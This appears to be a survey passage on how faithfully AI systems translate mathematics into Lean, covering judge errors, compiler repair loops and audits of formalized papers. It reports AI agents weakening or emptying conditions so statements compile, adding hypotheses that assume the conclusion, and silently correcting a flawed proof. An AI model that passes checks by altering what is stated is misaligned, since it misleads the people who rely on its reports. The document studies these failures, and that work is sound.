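Another of the agent's errors comes from Mathlib's convention that a singular matrix has the inverse 0. The exercise is to show that a matrix group, defined as a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10.

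### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran two newer models on the same statements, again with one attempt and no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable for these runs, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. For the eight earlier systems, dropping Gemini changes the verdict on at most three statements per system. The table includes GPT-5.2's own single attempt, judged the same way.

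| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 23.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Accepted by GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Compiles but rejected | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| Of these, translation errors | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Both newer models compiled more statements without tools than the agent had with them. The review found only 4 translation errors among the 54 rejections. It attributed 32 of the others to the judge, 11 to defective statements, and 7 to both. Counting the full gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points as mistranslations would therefore overstate the two models' error rate, putting it at roughly one theorem in eight.

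The clearest of the four errors is in a formula for the number of abelian groups with n elements, where isomorphic groups count as one. Claude Opus 5.5 set up the different group structures correctly, but Lean compared them using its built-in multiplication on the n elements instead of each structure's own. All the groups then count as the same, so the number in the Lean statement is always one, even though there are two abelian groups with four elements.

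The judge's errors are often obvious. One textbook states that two continuous maps from a Hausdorff space X to a space Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset. This is a mistake, because Y needs to be Hausdorff, not X. Both models translated the sentence as printed, in essentially the same way, but GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4 points and the other 10. In another case, it rejected a translation because it took a product of two permutations to be the inverse of the intended one, although computing the product in Lean gives the intended one.

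GPT-5.2 also graded translations of faulty statements inconsistently. One exercise implies that a product of two spaces is compact only if both spaces are, which is false when one is empty and the other is not compact. Claude Opus 5.5 added the condition that the spaces are nonempty. GPT-5.2 rejected this repair but gave GPT-6 Astra's literal version 10 points. On a statement about angles, it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version. Zhang and colleagues list 18 of the 227 statements as false, incomplete or undefined as written. Excluding those 18 reduces the gaps to 7.2 and 9.6 points and leaves the same 4 errors.

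The review may be biased, because Claude Opus 5.5 helped judge its own translations and GPT-6.1 Sol, which made the final decision in disputed cases, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. If the review again found 82.5% of the real errors, as it did on the human-labelled set, the expected number of real errors among the rejections would be at most 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models' errors may be harder to find than the agent's, which would make these numbers higher.

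Some of the evidence does not depend on any model's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean verified proofs that the two statements are equivalent in nine of these pairs. The proofs unfold definitions or match hypotheses and conclusions directly, rather than relying on the fact that any two true theorems are logically equivalent. One pair had identical text, yet GPT-5.2 gave one copy 10 points and the other 2.

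All four textbooks are public on GitHub, so they may have been in both models' training data. The books contain no Lean to memorize, but familiarity with a statement could still make it easier to translate, which may partly explain the high compile rates.

### Why a fixed judge understates better translators

A judge that was adequate for older systems can mislead about newer ones without getting any worse. Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling translations is unfaithful. The judge wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. It then rejects two groups:

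- unfaithful translations, which make up e(1 − m) of all that compile;
- faithful translations, which make up (1 − e)f.

The share of rejections that are real errors is the first group divided by both together:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Reviewers found 54 errors among the agent's rejected translations, and the audited sample suggests about 6 more among the accepted ones, so the judges missed about one error in ten. They also rejected about one faithful translation in ten. The next table therefore sets m and f to 10% and applies these rates to 1,000 compiling translations from a system that is wrong 30% of the time and from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

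| Per 1,000 compiling translations | e = 30% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 | 990 |
| Unfaithful and rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful but rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 270/340 = 79% | 9/108 = 8% |
| Accepted | 660 | 892 |

Both results are close to the figures Zhang and colleagues observed, 81% for the agent and 7% for the two newer models combined. The judge in the table is equally good in both columns. As the translator improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more faithful translations to reject by mistake. With these values, most rejections are mistaken when e is below 10%.

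The last row shows how this affects scores. The weaker system is right 70% of the time but scores 66%, losing 4 points, while the stronger one is right 99% of the time but scores 89% and loses nearly 10. A perfect translator would score 90%. Differences between systems also shrink, because each point of real improvement adds only 0.8 points to the score.

The ranking of the systems is still correct if m and f are the same for all of them, but f probably differs. GPT-5.2 rejected an estimated 8% of the agent's correct translations, 2% of Aristotle's, at least 11% of GPT-6 Astra's and at least 12% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Its most common mistake with the newer models was to reject a statement written in an equivalent but unusual way, so a model's style can lower its score.

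Regrading helps only a little. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the newer models' rejected translations five more times, 37 of the 50 that the review had cleared stayed rejected, and a majority of the new grades accepted 2 of the 4 real errors. Counting a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation raised the share of rejections that were real errors from 7% to 12%. Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference.

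The same arithmetic shows that GPT-5.2's rejections are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the 189 translations it accepted from each newer model. If GPT-5.2 misses one error in ten, as it did with the agent, the three errors found among its rejections of Claude Opus 5.5's translations suggest that it accepted less than one more. If the newer model's errors are subtler and GPT-5.2 misses nine in ten, the same three suggest that it accepted 27 more, or about one in seven of the translations it accepted. A human audit of the accepted translations would show which estimate is closer.

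## Does feedback from the compiler make translations more faithful?

The tool-using agent built on GPT-5.2 produced many more faithful translations than GPT-5.2 alone, but also many more misformalizations. One of the agent's tools was compiler feedback. A model can use this feedback to revise a draft that Lean rejects, but the result can be either a faithful statement or a wrong one that compiles, so the feedback's value depends on how often each happens.

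### The repair loop

In a repair loop, a model drafts a Lean statement, a program compiles it, and the model reads any error messages and rewrites the draft. *MathAdv* (2026) describes a simple version that repeats until the statement compiles. One early mistake can cause dozens of later errors, and a model that tries to fix them all may damage parts that were right. The loop in *Sage* (2026) therefore passes on only the first five errors and tells the model to start with the first. It also keeps a record of failed attempts to stop the model from alternating between two bad fixes.

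An agent can preserve a statement's meaning while revising its translation with compiler feedback. In one run that Zhang and colleagues show, the agent compiled a draft about a polynomial, looked up possible names such as `Polynomial.IsConstant`, and settled on the condition `p.natDegree ≠ 0`, which means that p is not constant.

However, an error message concerns only the form of a statement. If Lean rejects a condition, the model can express it properly or replace it with a weaker one that is easier to write. Either change will clear the error. The agent's runs ended as soon as Lean accepted a statement. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforced it.

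The agent's faulty theorem about logarithms, described in the previous section, shows where this can lead. In place of the textbook's condition on the images of loops under g, the agent wrote:

```
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x, ∃ γ₀ : Path (g (x : ℂ)) (g (x : ℂ)),
  Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

Here `Path x x` is the type of loops that start and end at x, `Path.refl` is the loop that stays at one point, and `Path.Homotopic` means that one loop can deform into the other. To write the image of γ under g as a path, the agent would have needed to prove in Lean that g is continuous on the domain Z. To place that path in the plane without 0, as the textbook requires, it would also have needed to prove that g is never 0 on the path. The agent avoided both proofs by requiring only some loop γ₀. Even with the correct image loop, the condition would always hold, because the agent let loops deform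 in the whole plane, where every loop can shrink to a point. We can't tell from the final text whether an error message prompted these changes, but both remove something that is hard to get the compiler to accept.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent was formalizing a conjecture by Erdős. The agent wrote a condition meant to restrict how a process moves between numbers, but a process that never moves also satisfies it.

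### Eight combinations of tools

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by running GPT-5.2 on all 227 textbook statements with every combination of three tools. The first, feedback, let the model compile its drafts and read the errors. The second, search, let it look up Mathlib names and definitions and search the web. The third supplied a draft by Herald. As before, a translation counts as accepted if Lean and both LLM judges accept it.

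| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected by the judges | Accepted among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| Draft | 65 | 56 | 9 | 86% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 | 73% |
| Draft and search | 121 | 84 | 37 | 69% |
| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 63% |
| Feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 | 70% |
| Feedback and draft | 207 | 122 | 85 | 59% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 | 66% |

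The table contains four pairs of rows that differ only in feedback. On average, feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points and the acceptance rate by 27.2, so the share of translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges rose by 22.1 points. Not all of these are misformalizations, since human reviewers considered about a fifth of the all-tools agent's rejected translations faithful. If that share holds for the other combinations, about 18 of the 22 points are misformalizations.

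Feedback greatly increased the number of faithful translations, but a smaller share of the translations that compiled were faithful. The judges accepted 83% of the compiled translations produced without any tools and 63% of those produced with feedback alone.

Part of this drop would occur even if the loop never damaged a draft, because the statements GPT-5.2 can compile unaided are probably easier than the ones feedback adds. Adding feedback alone gained 90 accepted translations and lost 8. Even those 8 may be chance, because results varied a lot between runs. Adding search to feedback, for example, gained 30 and lost 25. So most of the new misformalizations came from statements that had previously failed to compile. The experiment can't show whether their first drafts were already wrong or became wrong during repair.

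Search raised acceptance by 8.5 points on average and did not clearly change the number of rejected translations. Most of this gain came when the model had no compiler feedback. With feedback, search lowered the compile rate by 5.1 points and left acceptance about the same, so it mainly removed misformalizations. The model also compiled its drafts about 30% less often, perhaps because it looked names up instead of guessing them. Herald's drafts had no measurable effect on acceptance and raised the share of rejected translations by 3 points.

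The results also depend on the model. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5.2, with all three tools, it compiled fewer statements (about 76%), but the judges accepted about 65% of all statements, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2. The gap between the compiled and accepted rates was only 11 points, so a repair loop can produce fewer misformalizations than it did with GPT-5.2.

### Longer runs

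Acceptance fell sharply as runs grew longer. The next table combines results from the four versions that received feedback. Each step is one action by the agent, such as a search or a compilation.

| Steps in the run | Runs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 199 | 82.9% |
| 3–5 | 199 | 68.3% |
| 6–9 | 180 | 62.8% |
| 10–12 | 92 | 50.0% |
| 13–18 | 81 | 42.0% |
| 19–24 | 157 | 11.5% |

The last figure exaggerates the loss of meaning because it includes runs that never produced a compiling statement. The four versions had 111 such runs in total, and most should be among the longest, since a run normally continued until the statement compiled in Lean or the agent reached the limit of 24 steps. If all 111 were in the last row, the judges accepted 18 of the 46 translations there that compiled, or 39%. That rate is close to the one in the row above and still less than half the rate for the shortest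 runs.

Hard statements take more steps, so the table doesn't prove that repeated repair causes the errors. But reviewers can use the number of attempts as a warning sign without extra work, and look more closely at translations that compiled only after many.

### Codex on 1,966 algebra exercises

Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the exercises in Dummit and Foote. GPT-5 had one attempt at each exercise. After each failed attempt, Codex, an agent built on GPT-5, received its code and Lean's error message and tried again, until the code compiled or it ran out of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the files, whether or not they compiled.

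| | GPT-5, one attempt | Codex, with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises where at least one theorem or definition compiled | 44.1% | 95.5% |
| Files judged faithful | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Files judged partly faithful | 46.8% | 38.4% |
| Files judged unfaithful or vacuous | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| "Conclusion too weak" labels | 189 | 338 |
| "Missing hypothesis" labels | 174 | 305 |
| "Wrong structure" labels | 331 | 215 |
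| "Wrong object" labels | 253 | 120 |

The compile rate more than doubled, but the share of faithful files rose by only 6 points. GPT-5 produced nothing for 157 exercises, and counting those as failures would increase that rise to about 10 points. The judge also graded files that did not compile, so fixing only the syntax would not have raised the score. The small rise therefore suggests that the retries mostly fixed syntax.

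Codex was labeled less often than GPT-5 for using the wrong object or structure, but it received nearly 80% more labels for weak conclusions and 75% more for missing hypotheses, on only 10% more files. This pattern would be expected if a model got past the compiler by leaving things out. But the judge was not calibrated on experts, and access to error messages is not the only difference between Codex and a single call to GPT-5.

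### What the compiler repairs

To tell whether a repair changed a translation's form or its meaning, we need to know whether the rejected draft already had the right meaning. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, sorted translations by whether they compiled and whether they had the right meaning. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated the 186 test problems of ProofNet#, and Claude Opus 4.7 compared each translation with the reference statement. For translations that did not compile, Opus judged whether they would match the reference once someone fixed the errors.

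| | One attempt | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

By this count, most of the drafts Lean rejected already had the right meaning, and the loop turned 23 of the 61 into faithful translations that compile. Many of the drafts it could not repair used plausible names that don't exist in Mathlib. Lean reports that a name is unknown but doesn't supply the right one, which partly explains why search helped GPT-5.2.

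The number of misformalizations fell from 16 to 10, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the original 16, 14 became faithful, and 8 new misformalizations appeared. Compiler feedback can't have fixed those 14, though Dai and colleagues describe them as rescued, because a statement that compiles produces no error message and the loop stops there. More likely, the model wrote a different first draft in the second run, or the judge changed its verdict.

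Another result casts doubt on the value of the error messages. Dai and colleagues tested a method that draws four translations and keeps the first that compiles, without ever showing the model the messages. With a budget of four attempts, using the compiler to select translations worked as well as using it to correct them. Both methods ended with 131 faithful translations and recovered 23 of the 61 sound drafts.

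These results look much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, and the length of the loop may be one reason. DeepSeek had at most three retries and left 45 problems uncompiled, while GPT-5.2 had up to 24 steps and, with feedback alone, left only 24 of 227. A loop that stops early leaves more statements untranslated but has fewer chances to produce something that merely compiles. The judges also differed, and in the study by Dai and colleagues the result depends on the measure. The faithful share was 44.1% both before and after the retries when a program compared the structure of each translation with the reference, but it rose from 51.1% to 70.4% when Opus judged the translations. Dai and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to harmless rewording that the program counts as a difference.

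### Checking the meaning inside the loop

If the compiler can't detect a change of meaning, one remedy is to add a check that can. ReForm, a model by Chen and colleagues, critiques and revises its own drafts in one continuous output, without running Lean.

A model trained only on its final answers could learn to write empty critiques that approve everything. Chen and colleagues therefore used two kinds of reward. The final statement earned 1 point if it compiled and an LLM judge found it faithful. Each critique earned 1 point if a second judge found it accurate, so the model lost points for inventing errors, missing real ones or stopping too early. The training method combines these rewards by working backwards from the end:

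Gₜ = clip(rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, r_min, r_max)

Here rₜ is the reward for round t, Gₜ is the total credit for that round, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. A round gets credit for an accurate critique and for the progress that follows. The clip function keeps the total between 0 and 1, the smallest and largest possible single rewards, so credit can't pile up over many rounds.

ReForm-32B scored 22.6 points higher on average than the best earlier model, but the two models had different training data. A fairer comparison is with an 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on ReForm's data to translate in one pass.

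| Share judged faithful | miniF2F | ProofNet | Putnam | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| ReForm-8B | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |
| ReForm-8B without rewards for critiques | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |

Self-review helped most on the harder contests, although the AIME gain is only 9 problems out of 30. Rewarding the critiques made no difference on the two easier sets. The judge that scored the translations came from the same model family as the one that graded critiques in training, so ReForm may have learned to write translations that the judge accepts even when they are wrong. This is less of a concern because human checkers found 69.4% of ReForm-8B's ProofNet translations correct, slightly more than the judge did. They did not check the one-pass model, so the size of the gain still depends on the judge's scores.

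Other systems use separate models to check the meaning. The system in *FaithSieve* (2026) adds a report on any change of meaning to the prompt for the next draft, and attempts a proof only after the statement passes this check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) scores a translation by comparing what it implies with what the source should imply, and reports that feeding this score back to the translator cut the rate of altered meanings by 47%.

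Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. Their model must first write a statement that compiles in Lean. Two other language models then act as judges, comparing the statement with the source, and both must approve it. Lean checks the statement again after any revision. The table gives the share of problems for which a single run produced a statement that compiled and that both judges approved.

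| Feedback | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 60.9% | 23.7% |
| Compiler | 81.1% | 75.7% | 41.7% |
| Compiler and meaning check | 94.5% | 89.8% | 65.4% |

On CombiBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, compiler feedback raised the compile rate by 36 points and the judged accuracy by 18, so half of the additional translations that compiled were wrong by the judges' standard. On the other two benchmarks, about a quarter of them were wrong.

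The gains from the meaning check are harder to interpret because the same two judges guided the revisions and graded the results. In a separate test, the judges wrongly accepted 5.8% of subtly altered statements. As with repeated sampling, the risk grows with each attempt. If errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of four wrong versions is about 21%. A loop that stops at the first approval therefore tends to select translations that the judges wrongly accept, just as a compiler loop selects statements that compile, whether or not they are faithful.

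Human experts also graded 100 problems from each benchmark, with three voting on each. They found 95% of the translations faithful on FormalMATH-Lite and 85% on ProverBench, close to the judges' figures. On CombiBench they found only 49% faithful, compared with 22% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, the best earlier model they graded. Checking the meaning probably helped there too, but 90 of the 100 CombiBench translations compiled, and 41 of those were still wrong.

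## How often do errors survive in formalized research papers?

A theorem in a research paper often makes little sense on its own. It may use a definition from page 3, an assumption made at the start of a section, and notation from another paper. A remark may include no proof beyond the phrase "by a similar argument". Anyone who translates such a paper into Lean has to recover all this and write any definitions that Mathlib lacks.

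Projects at this level usually translate the proofs as well as the statements. This exposes many of the misformalizations that make a statement false. It can also introduce new errors, because a system that can't prove a statement may add a hypothesis that makes the proof possible, and Lean will accept the proof of the altered statement.

One remedy is to forbid such changes. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first translates every statement and then freezes them all, so that the prover can edit only the proofs and add helper lemmas. The system turned 479 pages, mostly from textbooks on real and convex analysis, into 153,853 lines of Lean and proved every frozen statement. Freezing keeps the prover from weakening a theorem, but it also preserves any mistake already in the statement. The prover also cannot add an assumption that the proof needs but the source omitted.

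### Twenty optimization papers

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement for whole papers. It covers 20 papers on mathematical optimization, published between 1983 and 2024 and totaling 411 pages. The system, built on GPT-5.6-Terra, extracts the definitions, assumptions, lemmas, theorems and relevant remarks from each PDF and records which items depend on which. One agent translates an item, another compares the translation with the source, and a third repairs any mismatch. Other agents then write the proofs. If their attempts fail repeatedly and the agent that plans the proof identifies a missing assumption, the system may add that assumption to the statement. All 20 projects compiled without any `sorry`.

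Four optimization experts with Lean experience then compared the final statements with the papers. Each reviewed five papers and cross-checked five that a colleague had reviewed, so every paper had two reviewers. They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful.

The results for the individual papers add up to 473 of 497 correct, or 95.2%, which leaves 24 errors instead of 21. The projects contain 494 Lean files, so Bai and colleagues probably divided by the number of files by mistake.

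The errors are unevenly spread. Thirteen of the 20 papers have none, three have one each, and the other four have 21 in total: six in a 2002 paper by Alvarez and colleagues, six in one by Lorenz and Pock, and nine in two papers by Adly and Attouch. In those four papers, nearly one item in five is wrong, compared with 3 of 383 in the other sixteen. If the errors had fallen at random, 13 or 14 papers would have contained at least one, instead of seven. Errors in the same paper may share a cause, such as a bad definition, so a reviewer who finds one error in a formalized paper should expect more.

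The conditions for formalizing these papers were favourable. Bai and colleagues had prepared a library of about 48,000 lines, based partly on a convex analysis textbook, and it supplied many definitions that Mathlib lacks. All the papers come from one field, and some are classics, including Nesterov's five-page 1983 paper introducing a faster method for convex optimization. A new paper in a field without such a library would probably be harder to formalize.

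The choice of model made no difference in a small comparison. Before any proving began, reviewers accepted 80 of 81 statements from three of the papers, whether GPT-5.6-Terra or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had written them. But those three papers account for only one of the 24 errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about the papers that contained the other 23.

That one error is in a remark by Abbas and Attouch about a moving point that approaches a solution. They assume that the Kadec–Klee property holds, which upgrades a weak kind of convergence to the ordinary kind, and conclude that the point converges in the ordinary sense. The Lean version never mentions the moving point. With the property abbreviated to a name, it amounts to this:

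```
theorem kadec_klee_property : KadecKlee → KadecKlee := id
```

The theorem states that the property implies itself, and the proof, `id`, is the function that returns its input. The agent that compares statements with their sources approved the theorem. The paper's remark begins "By a similar argument", so the agent needed the earlier theorems to work out the conclusion.

Checks by models alone have failed on a much larger scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several Lean users who examined the library. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved the parts of an algebraic geometry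 book that were already in Mathlib and failed on the rest. These are forum comments on individual books, not a systematic audit, but they show that the 95% figure doesn't carry over to other systems.

### When the prover changes a statement

Bai and colleagues print one change that they accept and one that they reject. The acceptable change is to a theorem by Moudafi and Oliny about an algorithm that produces a sequence of points x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on. The theorem states that the points converge weakly to a solution of the problem. While trying to prove it, the system added two hypotheses:

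```
(hS_nonempty : ((A + svEmbed B).zeros).Nonempty)
(h_norm_diff_tendsto :
  Tendsto (fun n : ℕ => ‖x (n+1) - x n‖) atTop (𝓝 0))
```

`hS_nonempty` means that the problem has a solution, and `h_norm_diff_tendsto` means that the distance between consecutive points tends to 0. The printed theorem lists neither assumption, but its proof begins by choosing a solution and later uses the shrinking distances "by hypothesis". So the system restored assumptions that Moudafi and Oliny had made without listing them.

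Assuming that a solution exists is harmless, since without one the points would have nothing to converge to. The condition on distances is less clearly harmless, because Bai and colleagues do not show that it follows from the listed assumptions. A mathematician who applies the theorem as printed may therefore be relying on more than Lean has checked. Still, the gap is in the paper, and the attempt to prove the theorem exposed it.

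The unacceptable change concerns a theorem by Adly and Attouch about a point that slides downhill on a convex surface against dry friction. They prove that its speed never increases and that the speed multiplied by the time t tends to 0. The Lean theorem has the same conclusion, but this is one of its hypotheses:

```
(hvelocity_limit : Filter.Tendsto dz Filter.atTop (nhds 0))
```

Here `dz` is the velocity, so the theorem assumes that the point slows towards a standstill. This is a weaker form of what the theorem should prove, and Adly and Attouch derive it from their other assumptions. The Lean version also requires the user to supply a rule that gives the velocity at each position and to prove the rule's properties, although constructing this rule is part of the paper's proof. It also assumes that once the point stops, it never moves again.

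The altered theorem is true and its proof is valid, but it assumes much of what the original theorem was supposed to prove. Anyone who uses it must first prove those assumptions, whereas the experts' repaired version derives them.

The added hypotheses in the two theorems look alike in Lean, so a reviewer has to read the paper's proof as well as its theorem to tell a restored assumption from an invented one. Comparing the statement from before the proof with the final one would at least show which hypotheses to check.

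### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to the Xena post, about 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed it did. He has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

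Buzzard's example is a paper that proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper proves it for every dimension, residue field and characteristic. But the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is not the full conjecture, though he calls it impressive in itself.

These 38 cases are not misformalizations. The Lean theorem may translate Corollary 5.4 perfectly, and the only mistake would be to assume that a paper's Lean code covers the result in its title. The 13% figure is not an error rate for the release either. For many of the other results, nobody has yet systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper's, although Buzzard has no reason to expect the comparisons to fail.

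The Lean code can also cover the main theorem but omit a consequence. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, describes OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture by Kaplansky. Under the conjecture, if two elements of an algebra built from a group and a field satisfy ab = 1, then ba = 1. OpenAI constructed a group for which this fails. By an earlier theorem of Elek and Szabó, such a group cannot be sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. The Lean statement does not include the claim that the group is not sofic, so that claim depends on the earlier theorem and on ordinary peer review.

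Precise citations can prevent misunderstandings about what a formalization covers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) cites OpenAI's documents on the scope of two formalizations and names individual Lean theorems and their files. Readers can look up exactly what Lean has checked.

OpenAI had announced ten other results in August, all with Lean proofs of the main theorems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of these results and found no confirmed errors in the main results after further checking. The reviews vary in depth, though, and one reviewer found some of the analysis in the eighth result too compressed to verify.

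One apparent error came from extracting text from a PDF. A formula in the sixth result contains the probability of failure, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. The extraction software dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to be about success, which led to an objection in an early audit. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after checking the typeset version. The system that Bai and colleagues built also starts from PDFs, so a similar extraction error could change a theorem before any model tries to translate it.

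### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, together with a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof does not faithfully translate the paper, and they give two detailed examples.

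The simpler one concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus. Here F is a known smooth function with mean 0, φ is the unknown, and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so its bound is weaker.

A short calculation supports the paper's version. It splits F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and follows the size of each wave:

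1. Because F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its wave at k is at most a constant times |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Solving for φ multiplies that size by at most a constant times |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|ᵐ.
4. The product is at most a constant times |k|⁻³. About r pairs lie at distance r from the origin, so the total is comparable to the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite.

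Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, but the Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that requires five. The main theorem is unaffected because F has derivatives of every order, and Lean has confirmed that the rest of the argument works with the weaker lemma.

The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must coincide. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a large region. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's only at almost every moment. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary case of it, perhaps because that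 was easier to formalize.

Both objections are about whether the formal proof matches the informal one, and neither is about an error in the final theorem or in a definition. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

OpenAI also promised less than a line-by-line translation of the proof. The introduction to the repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers it accompanies. For Navier–Stokes, it lists two final theorems, one for the whole of space and one for periodic flows. Each states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no suitable smooth solution lasts forever. The two examples are mistranslations of what OpenAI said it had formalized if "results" includes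 every lemma, but not if it means only these theorems.

The objection does matter to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the Lean proof establishes the claim even though the proof it was supposed to translate is wrong.

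Such differences may be quick to find once somebody knows where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues named the lemma or formula that worried them, GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in about three minutes each time. They then checked the details by hand, which they describe as very time-consuming. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, though their examination of it is only preliminary.

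A separate dispute about the same result concerns whether the official problem matches the question mathematicians wanted answered. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is in the official problem, so even a perfectly faithful translation into Lean would preserve it.

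### Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten August results refutes a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. Every group G has an associated algebra of operators, its group von Neumann algebra L(G). MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* states that if G has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC) and a rigidity condition known as property (T), then L(G) determines G. OpenAI constructed infinitely many such groups, no two isomorphic, whose algebras are all isomorphic.

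A challenge to this result could be more fundamental than the objections to the Navier–Stokes proof. Suppose a critic argued that OpenAI's groups are not ICC or lack property (T). The fault would have to be in a formal definition if the Lean theorem includes both conditions, or in the formal statement if it leaves one out. Someone would have to read the Lean text to settle it.

The available evidence favours OpenAI, although the result has had little review. Sienicki and Sienicki found only one assessment of it. According to that assessment, the main construction is sound and the issues are mostly with notation and presentation. In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). MathWorld does the same, but a reference entry isn't evidence that anyone has checked the definitions.

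The conjecture would be false even if OpenAI's construction failed. Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed two explicit groups that refute it. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, also gives an explicit pair. Neither pair confirms OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional" formalization of Zhou's counterexample. This presumably means that the Lean proof assumes some of the facts it needs.

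### Is faithful translation impossible in principle?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem from which they conclude that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from an example. Suppose p₁, p₂, … lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. For polynomial pₑ, let nₑ be the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and let rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1). Suppose a textbook then remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

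The identity is trivial, but rₑ may not exist. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve it for every n, so no n is without a solution and nₑ is undefined. A Lean translation can hide this:

```
noncomputable def n_e : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B_e n}
```

`B_e n` means that the equation has no solution for this n. `sInf` gives the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty, a convention similar to the one for division by zero. Lean therefore takes nₑ to be 0 and rₑ to be 1, and accepts a proof of the identity.

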